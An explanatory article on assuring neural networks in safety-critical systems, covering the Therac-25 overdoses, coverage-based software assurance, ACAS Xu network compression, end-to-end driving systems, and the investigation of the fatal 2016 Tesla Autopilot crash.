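# Neural networks in safety-critical software and the evidence of reliability they need

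## What is safety-critical software, and how does a neural network change it?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can cause death, injury or comparable harm. It runs in car brakes and stability systems, airliner flight controls, railway signalling, ventilators and radiation therapy machines. For decades it consisted of instructions that people wrote line by line. Engineers now use neural networks for part of the work. These are mathematical functions whose behaviour comes from training on examples. The established methods for showing that critical software is safe were developed for hand-written code.

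Whether a program is safety-critical depends on the system around it. NASA, the US space agency, uses hazard analysis to decide. Engineers list the ways a system could do harm, then look for software that plays a part in them. NASA's definition of software safety also includes software that mitigates or controls a hazard, such as the program in a fire alarm.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. That level varies by use and changes over time. For example, the Wright brothers accepted risks that no airline could impose on its passengers today.

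### From fault to accident

Engineers describe the path from a flaw to an injury as a chain, and much of their vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a flaw in the system, such as a wrong instruction, and it can lie dormant for years. When some input activates it, the fault produces an error, which is a wrong internal state, such as an incorrect number in memory. If the error reaches the system's outward behaviour, the system has failed. Many errors never get that far, because another component catches them or the program overwrites the wrong value before anything uses it.

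Safety engineers add two more links. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm in unlucky circumstances, and an accident is the harm itself.

The chain repeats at every scale, since the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. This matters for neural networks because machine learning researchers call any wrong output an "error". A network that labels a truck as open sky has failed as a component, but the wrong label is still only an internal error in the car, which may still brake because its radar has detected an obstacle.

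### The Therac-25

The standard example in the field is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). AECL installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

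The machine could treat shallow tissue with an electron beam or deeper tissue with X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode, and a separate set of parameters controlled the beam. In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen. She did this in under eight seconds, about the time the machine needed to set its bending magnets.

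The programmer had foreseen edits during those eight seconds. But the subroutine checked for them only while a flag was on, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first pass, with several magnets still to set. A later edit therefore changed the screen and moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam at its X-ray settings, and the program did not compare the turntable position with the beam settings.

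The fault was one misplaced instruction, which the operator activated by typing quickly. The resulting error was that the turntable and beam settings in memory disagreed. The software failed when it displayed "beam ready" anyway, and from then on there was a hazard, because the next keystroke would fire the wrong beam. The patient was supposed to receive 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across. The dose detectors saturated and showed an underdose. The screen read "Malfunction 54", which no manual at the hospital explained, and the operator, who was used to the machine stopping harmlessly, pressed the key to proceed. The man died five months later. A second Tyler patient died in May, three weeks after the same sequence of keys activated the fault again.

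An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that its fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began to practise on it, and he traced the trouble to the students' inventive ways of editing. Independent circuits in the Therac-20 monitored the beam and kept it from turning on when the fault occurred. AECL chose to leave some of these circuits and mechanical interlocks out of the Therac-25 and to use software for much of their job.

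AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming faults, but it assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" without justifying the figure. In January 1987, before AECL had made the changes it planned after the Tyler accidents, a different software fault caused another fatal overdose in Yakima, Washington. Leveson and Turner conclude that removing bugs one at a time does not make a system safe, because complex software will always contain another.

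### Reliability, safety and the limits of a design

Borger's blown fuses also show that reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires for a stated time under stated conditions. Borger's therapy machine was unreliable because it shut down three times a week, but it was safe in this respect.

A system can also be unsafe when every component works as specified. Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. As it descended in 1999, its landing legs unfolded and produced a spurious signal, as expected. The software interpreted the signal as touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software had both met their specifications. Leveson's everyday example is a driver who brakes too late and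 hits the car in front, even though the brakes work as well as brakes can.

A malfunction is a departure from what the designers specified, while a functional insufficiency is a hazard that comes from the limits of what they designed the system to do. Car makers have a separate body of practice for functional insufficiencies, called "safety of the intended functionality". The National Academies describe it as dealing with foreseeable misuse and with systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities. The same distinction applies to the fatal Tesla Autopilot crash of 2016, which involved a system that its makers had not designed to detect crossing traffic.

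Experts define "failure" differently. Leveson holds that a component that satisfies its requirements has not failed, however bad the requirements are. Avižienis and colleagues also call it a failure when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Two engineers can therefore agree on what happened in an accident but disagree about whether the software failed.

Leveson's thirty-year retrospective, *The Therac-25* (2017), attributes almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements and hardly any to coding mistakes, which makes the Tyler case unusual. She offers no count, so this is one investigator's judgement, though she has spent three decades on accident reports. If she is even roughly right, checking code against its requirements addresses the smaller part of the problem.

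### How engineers assure conventional software

Conventional assurance, the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety, nonetheless consists mostly of checking code against requirements. The usual process is drawn as a V. Engineers work down the left side, analysing hazards, turning them into written requirements, and turning the requirements into a design and then into code. They then work up the right side, testing each piece and then the assembled system against the matching level on the left.

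Engineers give each requirement an identifier and record which lines of code implement it and which tests exercise it. This practice, called tracing, helps them find requirements that have not been implemented and code that is suspect because it serves no stated requirement. People other than the programmer review the documents and the code.

Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. In revision D of its software engineering requirements, NASA asks for 100 percent "modified condition/decision coverage" of safety-critical software. This means the tests must produce every possible outcome of each decision in the program and show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome independently. Suppose a program turns a beam on if the turntable is in position *and* the operator has confirmed the dose. Three tests are enough, one with both conditions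 true and two with a different condition false each time. Ten conditions joined by "and" need at least eleven tests, out of 1,024 possible combinations, so the criterion is strict but practical to meet.

Code that the tests don't reach can be as informative as code they do. NASA's *SWE-189*, a handbook entry on code coverage, lists four explanations for a shortfall in coverage, including a missing requirement.

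AECL had done little of this. One programmer wrote the Therac-25 software in assembly language over several years, with very little documentation. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requested a test plan, the company replied that no single plan existed. The design would also break NASA's current rules, under which no single software event may initiate an identified hazard.

Coverage alone would probably not have saved the Tyler patients, though. A tester could have exercised every branch of the faulty subroutine by making an edit while the first magnet was being set, when the check still worked, and making none while the later magnets were set. The fault depended on when the edit was made, which coverage does not measure. Ed Miller, an FDA official, concluded at the time that testing was unlikely to find every fault of this sort, and that designers must therefore keep failures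 from becoming catastrophic. Conventional assurance provides a written account of what the software should do and links each item in that account to a place in the code, but it does not prove that the program has no faults.

### What a neural network is

A neural network takes in numbers and gives out numbers. If the input is a camera image, the incoming numbers are the brightness values of its pixels, and the outgoing ones might be a score for each kind of object: truck, pedestrian, traffic sign. In between are layers of simple units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant. In the most common design it then passes on the result if that is positive, and zero otherwise. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ thus computes

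max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A layer consists of many such units side by side, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. "Deep" networks have many layers. A network for vision commonly has millions of weights, and no engineer chooses any of them by hand.

Training sets them. First people label examples, for object recognition typically by drawing a box around each object in a picture and naming what is in it. The weights start out random. A training program runs a picture through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label. If the network gives a probability of 0.3 to "truck" for a picture that people have labelled "truck", one standard loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. At a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.1. Calculus shows for each weight which way a small change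 would reduce the loss, and the program shifts all the weights slightly in that direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over all the examples many times, until the average loss stops improving. Engineers then usually freeze the weights and install the network in the product, where it computes the same function until the next update.

### What the network changes

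Using a neural network first weakens the specification, the written account of what the software should do. The National Academies observe that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. Engineers can still write higher-level requirements, such as how often a system must detect a pedestrian at a given distance, and they can prescribe how much data to collect and how varied it must be. But nobody knows how to define, in terms of pixels, what it means for an image to contain a car, which is largely why a network is used.

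A specification by example is always incomplete, because no one can photograph every scene. Its users have to assume that the network's output will also be sensible for inputs that fall between familiar examples. Examples can also mislead. One network that told dogs from bears had learned from its training pictures to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear, though no engineer had asked for that.

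Another problem is that training lowers the average loss, so common cases affect the result more than rare ones. If 10 pictures out of 10,000 show an overturned truck, a network that gets all ten wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, and a slight gain on ordinary cars makes up for it. Engineers can give dangerous cases extra weight in training, but only if they have thought of those cases and have pictures of them.

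Tracing requirements to code and measuring test coverage no longer serve their purpose when the software is a neural network. The code that runs a network is a short set of loops that multiply and add, and it is much the same whether the network recognises trucks or tumours. No line corresponds to the requirement "recognise a truck", because that ability is spread over the weights, which a reviewer sees only as numbers. A few photographs will exercise practically every line, so a test team can report full coverage while learning almost nothing about how well the network recognises trucks.

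The fault, the first link of the chain, also becomes harder to find. In the Therac-25, an engineer could locate the fault and fix it. When a network misses a truck, the arithmetic is usually correct and the weights are the ones training produced. The fault could be considered the gap in the training data, the choice of network, or the decision to rely on a camera. And since no written requirement defines which pixels make a truck, it's often unclear whether the miss is a malfunction. Most such misses look more like functional insufficiencies, in which the component does what its makers built it to do but this is not enough.

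Repair is different too. Engineers correct a network mainly by training it further, and because the same weights serve many purposes, correcting one error can introduce another. In an invented detector with two inputs, x₁ measures how much of the view a large pale rectangle fills, and x₂ measures how much wheel is visible beneath it. The detector reports an obstacle when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds 1. With w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 1, a side-on truck with its wheels mostly hidden (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.2) scores 0.9, and the detector misses it. A big sign above the road (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0) scores 0.7, and the detector rightly ignores it. Further training on the truck raises each weight in proportion to its input, say to 1.2 and 1.1. The truck now scores 1.42, so the detector reports it. But the sign scores 1.2, so the detector also reports the sign as an obstacle and the car brakes for it.

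An engineer who had thought of signs would have included some in the new training data, and the network would have had to learn to rely more on the wheels. An engineer who had not thought of them would discover the problem only if a test happened to contain a sign, or when the system failed on the road. Changes to ordinary code can also have side effects, which is why the FDA wanted AECL to repeat rigorous testing after every modification. But a programmer can search for the places that use a changed variable, whereas almost every output of a network depends on almost every weight. Engineers can't avoid the problem by leaving a finished network unchanged, because new kinds of vehicle keep appearing on the roads. The National Academies regard continual data collection and retraining as a requirement for systems that work in such open surroundings.

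### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

The harm a network's mistake can do depends on who or what is there to catch it. For cars, the engineering association SAE International divides the possibilities into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
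| 2 (driver assistance) | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout, ready to take over without a prompt |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 (driverless operation) | Drives under set conditions and reaches a safe stop without help | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver could | Nothing |

The levels describe how driving is divided between the driver and the system, and a higher level does not mean better software. The same network could be used in a Level 2 car, where the safety argument depends on an attentive driver, and in a Level 4 car, where the rest of the system has to handle the network's errors.

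The "set conditions" in the table are called the operational design domain, which is the range of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. The National Academies give the example of a system meant only for freeways in daylight and good weather. Driver assistance systems also have such a domain, though the maker may leave the driver responsible for staying within it.

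The domain also tells engineers what a neural network's training data must cover. If the data omit part of the domain, or the car leaves it, the network receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, and it tends to raise the network's error rate. Ideally the system would detect when it was outside its domain and not operate there. Satellite positioning can establish that a car is on a freeway. Fog and failing light are harder to detect, because the car may have to assess them with a camera and another neural network. If that network underestimates the fog, the system keeps driving in conditions it wasn't designed for.

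## Why are neural networks being put into safety-critical systems?

Engineers accept these difficulties for several reasons, some stronger than others. For some tasks, above all recognising objects in camera images, nobody has written rules that work nearly as well as a trained network. A network can also store the results of a huge computation in very little memory, and it usually improves when trained on more examples. Developers also hope automation will prevent some of the accidents that people cause.

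### Tasks that nobody can write down as rules

Until about 2012, engineers built most object-recognition programs by writing code to pick out features they thought would matter, such as edges and corners, and then training a simple classifier on those features. A truck detector built this way might look for a long horizontal edge above dark, round shapes. It would miss a truck whose wheels were in deep shadow, but relaxing the rule about wheels would cause false alarms from walls and buildings.

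Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, who develop driving software at the chip maker NVIDIA, write in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) that decades of work on hand-coded object recognition had only limited success because people can't spell out the rules they use to recognise, for example, a truck. They also describe a highway bridge near their office in New Jersey. A rule-based program could steer along one stretch of it, but would probably fail fifty metres further on, where road workers have patched the surface so often that the visual cues are unclear.

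Convolutional networks overtook the older methods. Their first layer slides small grids of weights, perhaps five pixels by five, across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Training sets these weights, so the features come from the examples rather than an engineer's guess. Later layers combine simple features into more complicated ones. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program could name five candidates per photograph. AlexNet's five left out the right answer for 15.3 percent of the photographs, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. Sorting photographs is much easier than driving, but the contest compared the two approaches on the same pictures.

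The National Academies connect this ability to the places where such systems have to work. Engineers have fully mapped and modelled a closed world. A public road is an open world, where a car can meet obstacles and vehicles that nobody anticipated. One of the main reasons for considering machine learning is to operate in open worlds.

### Fitting a large computation into a small computer

In aircraft collision avoidance, engineers already had an instruction for every situation but lacked the memory to store them all. ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes too close. It describes an encounter by seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous instruction. For each combination of values, an optimisation run in advance scores five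 possible instructions (no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side). In flight, the computer looks up the nearest combination and selects the instruction with the best score.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started with a table of 600 million scores, five for each of 120 million combinations. The table took up over 2 gigabytes, even after its designers had thinned it out by a factor of 180. The researchers estimated that existing aircraft computers could hold a version smaller than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new computers is slow and expensive. They trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the scores. The network took up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the space, and its instruction differed from the table's in 2.02 percent of the combinations. Decision trees, the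 best alternative they tried, differed in more than 6 percent at sizes up to 100 megabytes.

The best and second-best instructions often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny numerical error can change which one scores highest. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the network reproduced only 72 to 74 percent of the table's turn instructions. The share rose to between 90 and 94 percent when the researchers used a loss that more heavily penalised errors that lowered the best instruction's score or raised another's.

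In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had about 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. The network can be safer than the table it approximates because the table jumps to the nearest stored combination, while the network's output changes smoothly between them. But the network was fifty times slower, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small ones, each handling one combination of previous instruction and time until loss of separation. The first set of small networks was fast enough but less safe than an updated table, with 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.47. After two changes to the training, the rate fell to 1.45, though the system reversed its instructions slightly more often than the table did. Networks of this size are also small enough for some of their properties to be proved mathematically, and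 *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several for an early set.

Later work has weakened the case for using a network here. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the widely used ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks agreed with 92 to 99 percent of the entries that call for no turn, but only 57 to 70 percent of those that call for a turn. Some of the mismatch may come from a difference in tables, since theirs cover about 450 million combinations and the one Julian and colleagues describe covers 120 million. Still, the networks did worst on the rarer entries, as is common in training, and those are the entries that require the system to act.

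Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without a network. They used binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no questions about the input in which branches that lead to the same results share storage. The diagrams reduced each table from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes and gave the same instruction as the table for every stored combination of inputs. However, they leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to weigh up several approaching aircraft at once, so for now the method handles only one.

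In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center combined a neural network with a small lookup table. They tested the network on every stored combination of inputs and, wherever it was wrong, put the right answer in the lookup table, which overrides the network in use. On a simplified stand-in for ACAS Xu's horizontal system, the network and its corrections together took up less than 5 megabytes. The full ACAS Xu would need considerably more. These exact methods depend on a complete table of right answers, which does not exist for camera images.

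ACAS Xu itself flew in tests in 2014, but the neural networks developed for it are research work. Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that using neural networks in certified, safety-critical aircraft electronics would be unprecedented. Christensen and colleagues list more recent research on visual landing guidance, runway detection and finding debris on runways. They report that developers have applied conventional aviation assurance to some learned components, such as one that reads runway signs, up to level C, the middle of five levels. The standard methods are not enough for the two stricter levels, which cover failures with the worst consequences.

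### Learning to drive from recorded driving

Neural networks have been given a much larger role in cars. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, an experimental NVIDIA system in which a single network turned the picture from one forward-facing camera into a steering command. The team recorded about 72 hours of people driving, with cameras filming the road and a computer logging the steering. They kept the parts where the driver was staying in a lane and trained the network to reproduce the driver's steering. Its early layers came to respond to the outlines of roads, even though nobody had explicitly trained it to recognize lane markings.

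Recordings of good driving are incomplete training data because a competent driver rarely shows how to recover from a mistake. A network trained only on these recordings drifts slowly off the road. The team therefore added pictures from cameras mounted to the left and right, and generated others by shifting and rotating the view. It paired each picture with the steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

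On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office, the network steered about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each human intervention lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulations, that is one intervention every five minutes. By 2020 its successor, PilotNet, averaged about 500 km of highway driving between takeovers, still with one camera and without maps. This was progress, but the rate of improvement can't be calculated from the two figures because they come from different roads.

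The 2020 account by Bojarski and colleagues also gives an example of a network improving with data. In December 2016, the team prepared a car for a demonstration in Las Vegas using recordings made on the course in rainy weather. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane after the fences and banners around the track changed. The engineers recorded the new conditions and retrained the network on site, and the car then drove well throughout the event. They didn't have to write a rule about fences, but they couldn't tell which other changes in scenery would cause the same trouble.

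Most driving software at the time consisted of separate modules. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence: perception finds and tracks objects, localisation works out where the car is, prediction estimates what other road users will do, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Developers could train a network for one module and leave the others unchanged, but people still decided what each module passed to the next. If perception passes on only a pedestrian's position and speed, the planner can't take into account that she is looking at her phone.

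End-to-end training removes that restriction. The developers compare the final driving path with a good one and use the error to adjust the weights, back to those that process the camera image. Each part thus learns what information is useful to the parts after it. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the term "end-to-end" describes a way of training, which also works for a system with several modules. People often take the term to mean a single undivided network.

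According to Fortune (2025), Tesla replaced hand-written driving commands with an end-to-end network in 2024, first in the city and then, at the end of September, on highways. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has said that the modular design was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, it is hard to write code that judges how far to cross a centre line to give a cyclist room. Fortune also cites drivers' reports from a tracking website, in which the distance between critical interventions in cities rose from 21 miles to 40 with newer software. Those figures come from volunteers and don't separate the effect of more data from that of a new design.

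Tesla has since added reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good driving instead of only having it copy examples. Release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) list an upgrade to this training stage and better vision in rare and low-visibility scenes. Tesla tells investors that the product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, so it is driver assistance (Level 2). Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) also reports that the company began unsupervised taxi rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026.

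Waymo, which operates driverless taxis (Level 4), trains its system end to end but keeps distinct parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three. The first combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data to locate objects quickly. The second is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which draws on Google's Gemini to interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the next lane is clear, the first part finds room to pass, but the second can signal that the car should turn around. The third, the decoder, uses the results from both to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path, which a separate layer in the car then checks.

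Vision-language-action models are neural networks that take in images and text and output movements. Waymo's system fits that description. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows it taking in text prompts and sensor data and outputting driving actions. The British company Wayve has gone further towards using a single network for the whole driving task, though its design also includes a "safety expert" subsystem. Wayve says the single-network approach adapts more easily to new cities.

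More driving does not necessarily supply the rare events that matter most. Waymo uses software to find poor decisions in its driverless trips and generate better alternatives, then trains on those alternatives. It also trains on simulated events, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant, for which a simulator generates camera and lidar data (Waymo, 2026). No fleet could collect such examples in quantity, but they help only as far as the simulated data resembles what the car's sensors would record in a real event.

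### Preventing human mistakes

People who argue that automated driving would improve safety often cite a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Its investigators examined 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and assigned the "critical reason" to a driver in 94 percent of them, after weighting. Typical reasons were looking away, driving too fast for the conditions or falling asleep.

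Automation would not necessarily prevent the 94 percent of crashes in which the critical reason was assigned to the driver. The critical reason is the last failure in the chain of events before a crash, and NHTSA warned against reading it as the cause. If a driver brakes too late on a badly lit road, the late braking is the critical reason even if better lighting would have prevented the crash. The survey also left out crashes that drivers prevented, perhaps by noticing a child behind a parked car. Automated systems make mistakes of their own, and one that prevented those 94 of every 100 crashes but caused 100 new ones would make the roads more dangerous. Only crash rates can show whether automated cars are safer than human drivers, and Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes for its cars.

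In medicine, a similar hope is that software will detect what a tired or hurried doctor misses. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, and about three quarters were in radiology. That fits the argument from perception, since reading a scan is another skill that experts have but can't fully explain. The list shows which products are authorised but not how often hospitals use them, and not every product on it contains a neural network.

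Many of these devices advise clinicians. For example, a program may mark a suspected bleed on a brain scan and move the scan up the radiologist's queue, but the radiologist still reads it. Some devices make decisions without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist.

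### The case for confining networks to limited roles

Some engineers think learned components should only advise, or act only within limits that conventional software enforces. According to the National Academies, safety engineers are sceptical of AI models, and some industry standards forbid certain uses of machine learning. Much of the scepticism is about error rates. On a photograph-sorting benchmark, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent, while critical conventional subsystems may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. The two rates measure different things, and a car's camera captures the same truck in many successive frames, so one wrong frame need not matter. Even so, the National Academies consider the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

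Networks also make mistakes that no person would. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) note in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that a network can detect, with high confidence, a pedestrian floating in mid-air. Ordinary code around the network can reject such detections with a simple rule, which is a good reason to include it. But no rule applied to the network's output can recover a pedestrian the network missed.

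In their 2020 paper, the NVIDIA engineers argue that large networks are hard to understand because the task itself is complicated, and that hand-written rules are unlikely to match a system trained on large amounts of driving data. They have an interest in saying so, but the history of image recognition since 2012 supports them on perception. They recommend using their network, PilotNet, as one component alongside other sensors and maps.

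Confining a neural network works well when something else can do its job. A lookup table can override an ACAS Xu network, and a radiologist can read the scan. In a driverless car, nothing else can do much of what the networks do. A fairly simple program can use lidar and radar distance measurements to brake for a large solid object without recognising what it is, but it can't distinguish a police officer's signal to proceed from an order to stop.

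Waymo compromises between the two positions by dividing its system into parts. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. When one part of the system has to list the objects around the car, engineers can compare that list with what was there, and the layer that checks the final path can check it against the list. If an object is missing from the list, though, the checking layer can catch the mistake only if it has another source of information, such as the raw lidar distances.

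## What happened in the fatal 2016 Tesla crash, and was it a software fault?

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove under the side of a truck trailer near Williston, Florida, and its driver died. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, was steering the car and controlling its speed. The official investigators concluded that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect traffic crossing the road ahead, that the software let drivers use it on roads where traffic crosses, and that this driver wasn't paying attention. Their conclusion differs from the common description of the crash as a neural network's failure to recognise a truck.

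Two US agencies examined the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign blame, published its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). NHTSA, the road safety regulator, reported on whether the car had a safety defect in *ODI Resume* (2017). A separate team working for NHTSA reconstructed the crash in *Special Crash Investigations* (2018).

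### The last ten seconds

The crash happened on a stretch of US Highway 27A with two lanes in each direction, a wide median, and side roads that join it without traffic lights. At 4:36 p.m., in clear, dry weather, the Tesla was heading east at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. A westbound truck with a 53-foot refrigerated trailer turned left across the eastbound lanes to reach a side road. The car hit the right side of the trailer and passed underneath, which tore off the car's roof. The car continued for about 910 feet, going through two wire fences and hitting a utility pole.

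The road west of the junction comes over a crest and then runs straight downhill. The NTSB calculated from this geometry that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. NHTSA's team repeated the approach with a rented car and truck, and found that the Tesla's driver could have clearly seen the whole truck and the junction for about 7 seconds, starting from 240 metres away. Either would have been enough time to stop. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard, at 0.8 g, would have needed about 120 metres.

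Neither the driver nor the car braked. The log shows the brakes off and the steering wheel almost straight for the last ten seconds. The driver's last recorded action, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the impact, was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph.

The truck driver told NHTSA's team that he stopped in the median, let another vehicle pass and set off before he noticed the Tesla coming over the crest. He thought he had time to finish the turn. His statements in the press had varied, and he refused to be interviewed by the NTSB. If he did stop, he would have set off at about the moment the Tesla crossed the crest, because a loaded truck would have needed roughly 6.3 to 7.3 seconds to reach the point of impact. The police cited him for failing to yield. His blood contained the active ingredient of cannabis, but the NTSB could not determine whether it had impaired him.

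The same figures suggest that the front of the truck crossed the Tesla's line of travel a little over two seconds before the impact, when the car was about 75 metres away. This rough estimate uses the acceleration NHTSA's team assumed and the point of impact, about 45 feet behind the truck's front end. An attentive driver could have started slowing earlier, on seeing the truck move towards the lane. A system that reacted only to objects already in its path would have had to brake immediately, and about as hard as a car can, to stop in time. Later braking would still have reduced the impact speed.

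### What Autopilot demanded of the driver

Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. During that time, it detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB.

Autopilot monitored driver engagement mainly by detecting small turning forces on the wheel. In version 7.1, which was installed on the car, the first visual warning came after one to five minutes without such a force at speeds above 45 mph. It came sooner if there was no vehicle ahead. At 45 mph or less, there was no warning unless the car was on a sharp enough curve. If the driver ignored the visual warning, a chime sounded after 15 seconds and a louder one 10 seconds later. After another 5 seconds, the car began slowing to a stop in its lane. The driver could reset the sequence any number of times by touching the wheel.

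On this trip the driver received seven visual warnings. Six progressed to the first chime, and none to the second. He therefore did everything the system enforced, even though his hands were off the wheel about 99 percent of the time. According to NHTSA's team, the system detected his hands for 3 seconds and issued no warnings in the final six minutes, after he last switched Autopilot on.

No one knows what he was doing instead. The car contained a laptop and a mount for it on the passenger side, but, contrary to news reports, investigators found no portable DVD player and no evidence that he had been watching a film. He had reason to trust the system. Tesla's logs show that he had driven more than 26,000 miles with Autopilot since October 2015, 81 percent of the distance the car covered in that time.

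### The road limits in the manual and in the software

In the owner's manual, Tesla restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". Traffic can enter and leave limited-access roads only by ramps, so nothing crosses them. US-27A is not a limited-access road, because it has junctions and private driveways. But Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, pointed out that it is arguably a highway and that very few owners read the manual.

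The software used a different test and classed US-27A as a "preferred" road, apparently because of the median. It would have allowed cruise speeds of up to 90 mph there. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used Autopilot on an undivided two-lane road. The software classed that road as "non-preferred", but the only restriction was a cap of 5 mph above the speed limit. Autopilot had an operational design domain, the set of conditions it was meant for, but the driver was responsible for staying inside it.

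Tesla could have enforced the limit, because the car already used satellite positioning, commercial map data and its camera to determine what kind of road it was on. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers automatically restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions those systems were designed for.

### Why the brakes did not respond

Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017) summarises the investigators' technical file on the sensors. A single black-and-white camera faced forward through the windscreen. A radar behind the front grille had a specified range of 525 feet (160 metres) in ideal conditions. Ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers covered only short distances. A processing unit from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, identified objects in the camera image and combined them with the radar data.

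The camera's role was to detect and identify objects. Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip identified them using a large collection of images of the rear of vehicles, because automatic braking was mainly meant to prevent rear-end collisions. According to NHTSA, the side of a trailer would not have counted as a true target in that collection.

The radar measured distance and closing speed, and its logic was designed for a vehicle travelling in the same direction as the Tesla. A trailer crossing at right angles has almost no speed along the road, so its echo can resemble that of a bridge, an overhead sign or a parked car. A car passes many of these and must not brake for them.

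Automatic braking required both the camera and the radar to detect the obstacle. This greatly reduces false alarms, but it also means the car won't brake automatically if either sensor misses the obstacle. Suppose, with invented figures, that each sensor independently misses one in ten real obstacles and raises a false alarm for one in a hundred harmless objects. Requiring both sensors to detect an obstacle reduces false alarms to one in ten thousand harmless objects, but raises the share of real obstacles missed from 10 to 19 percent.

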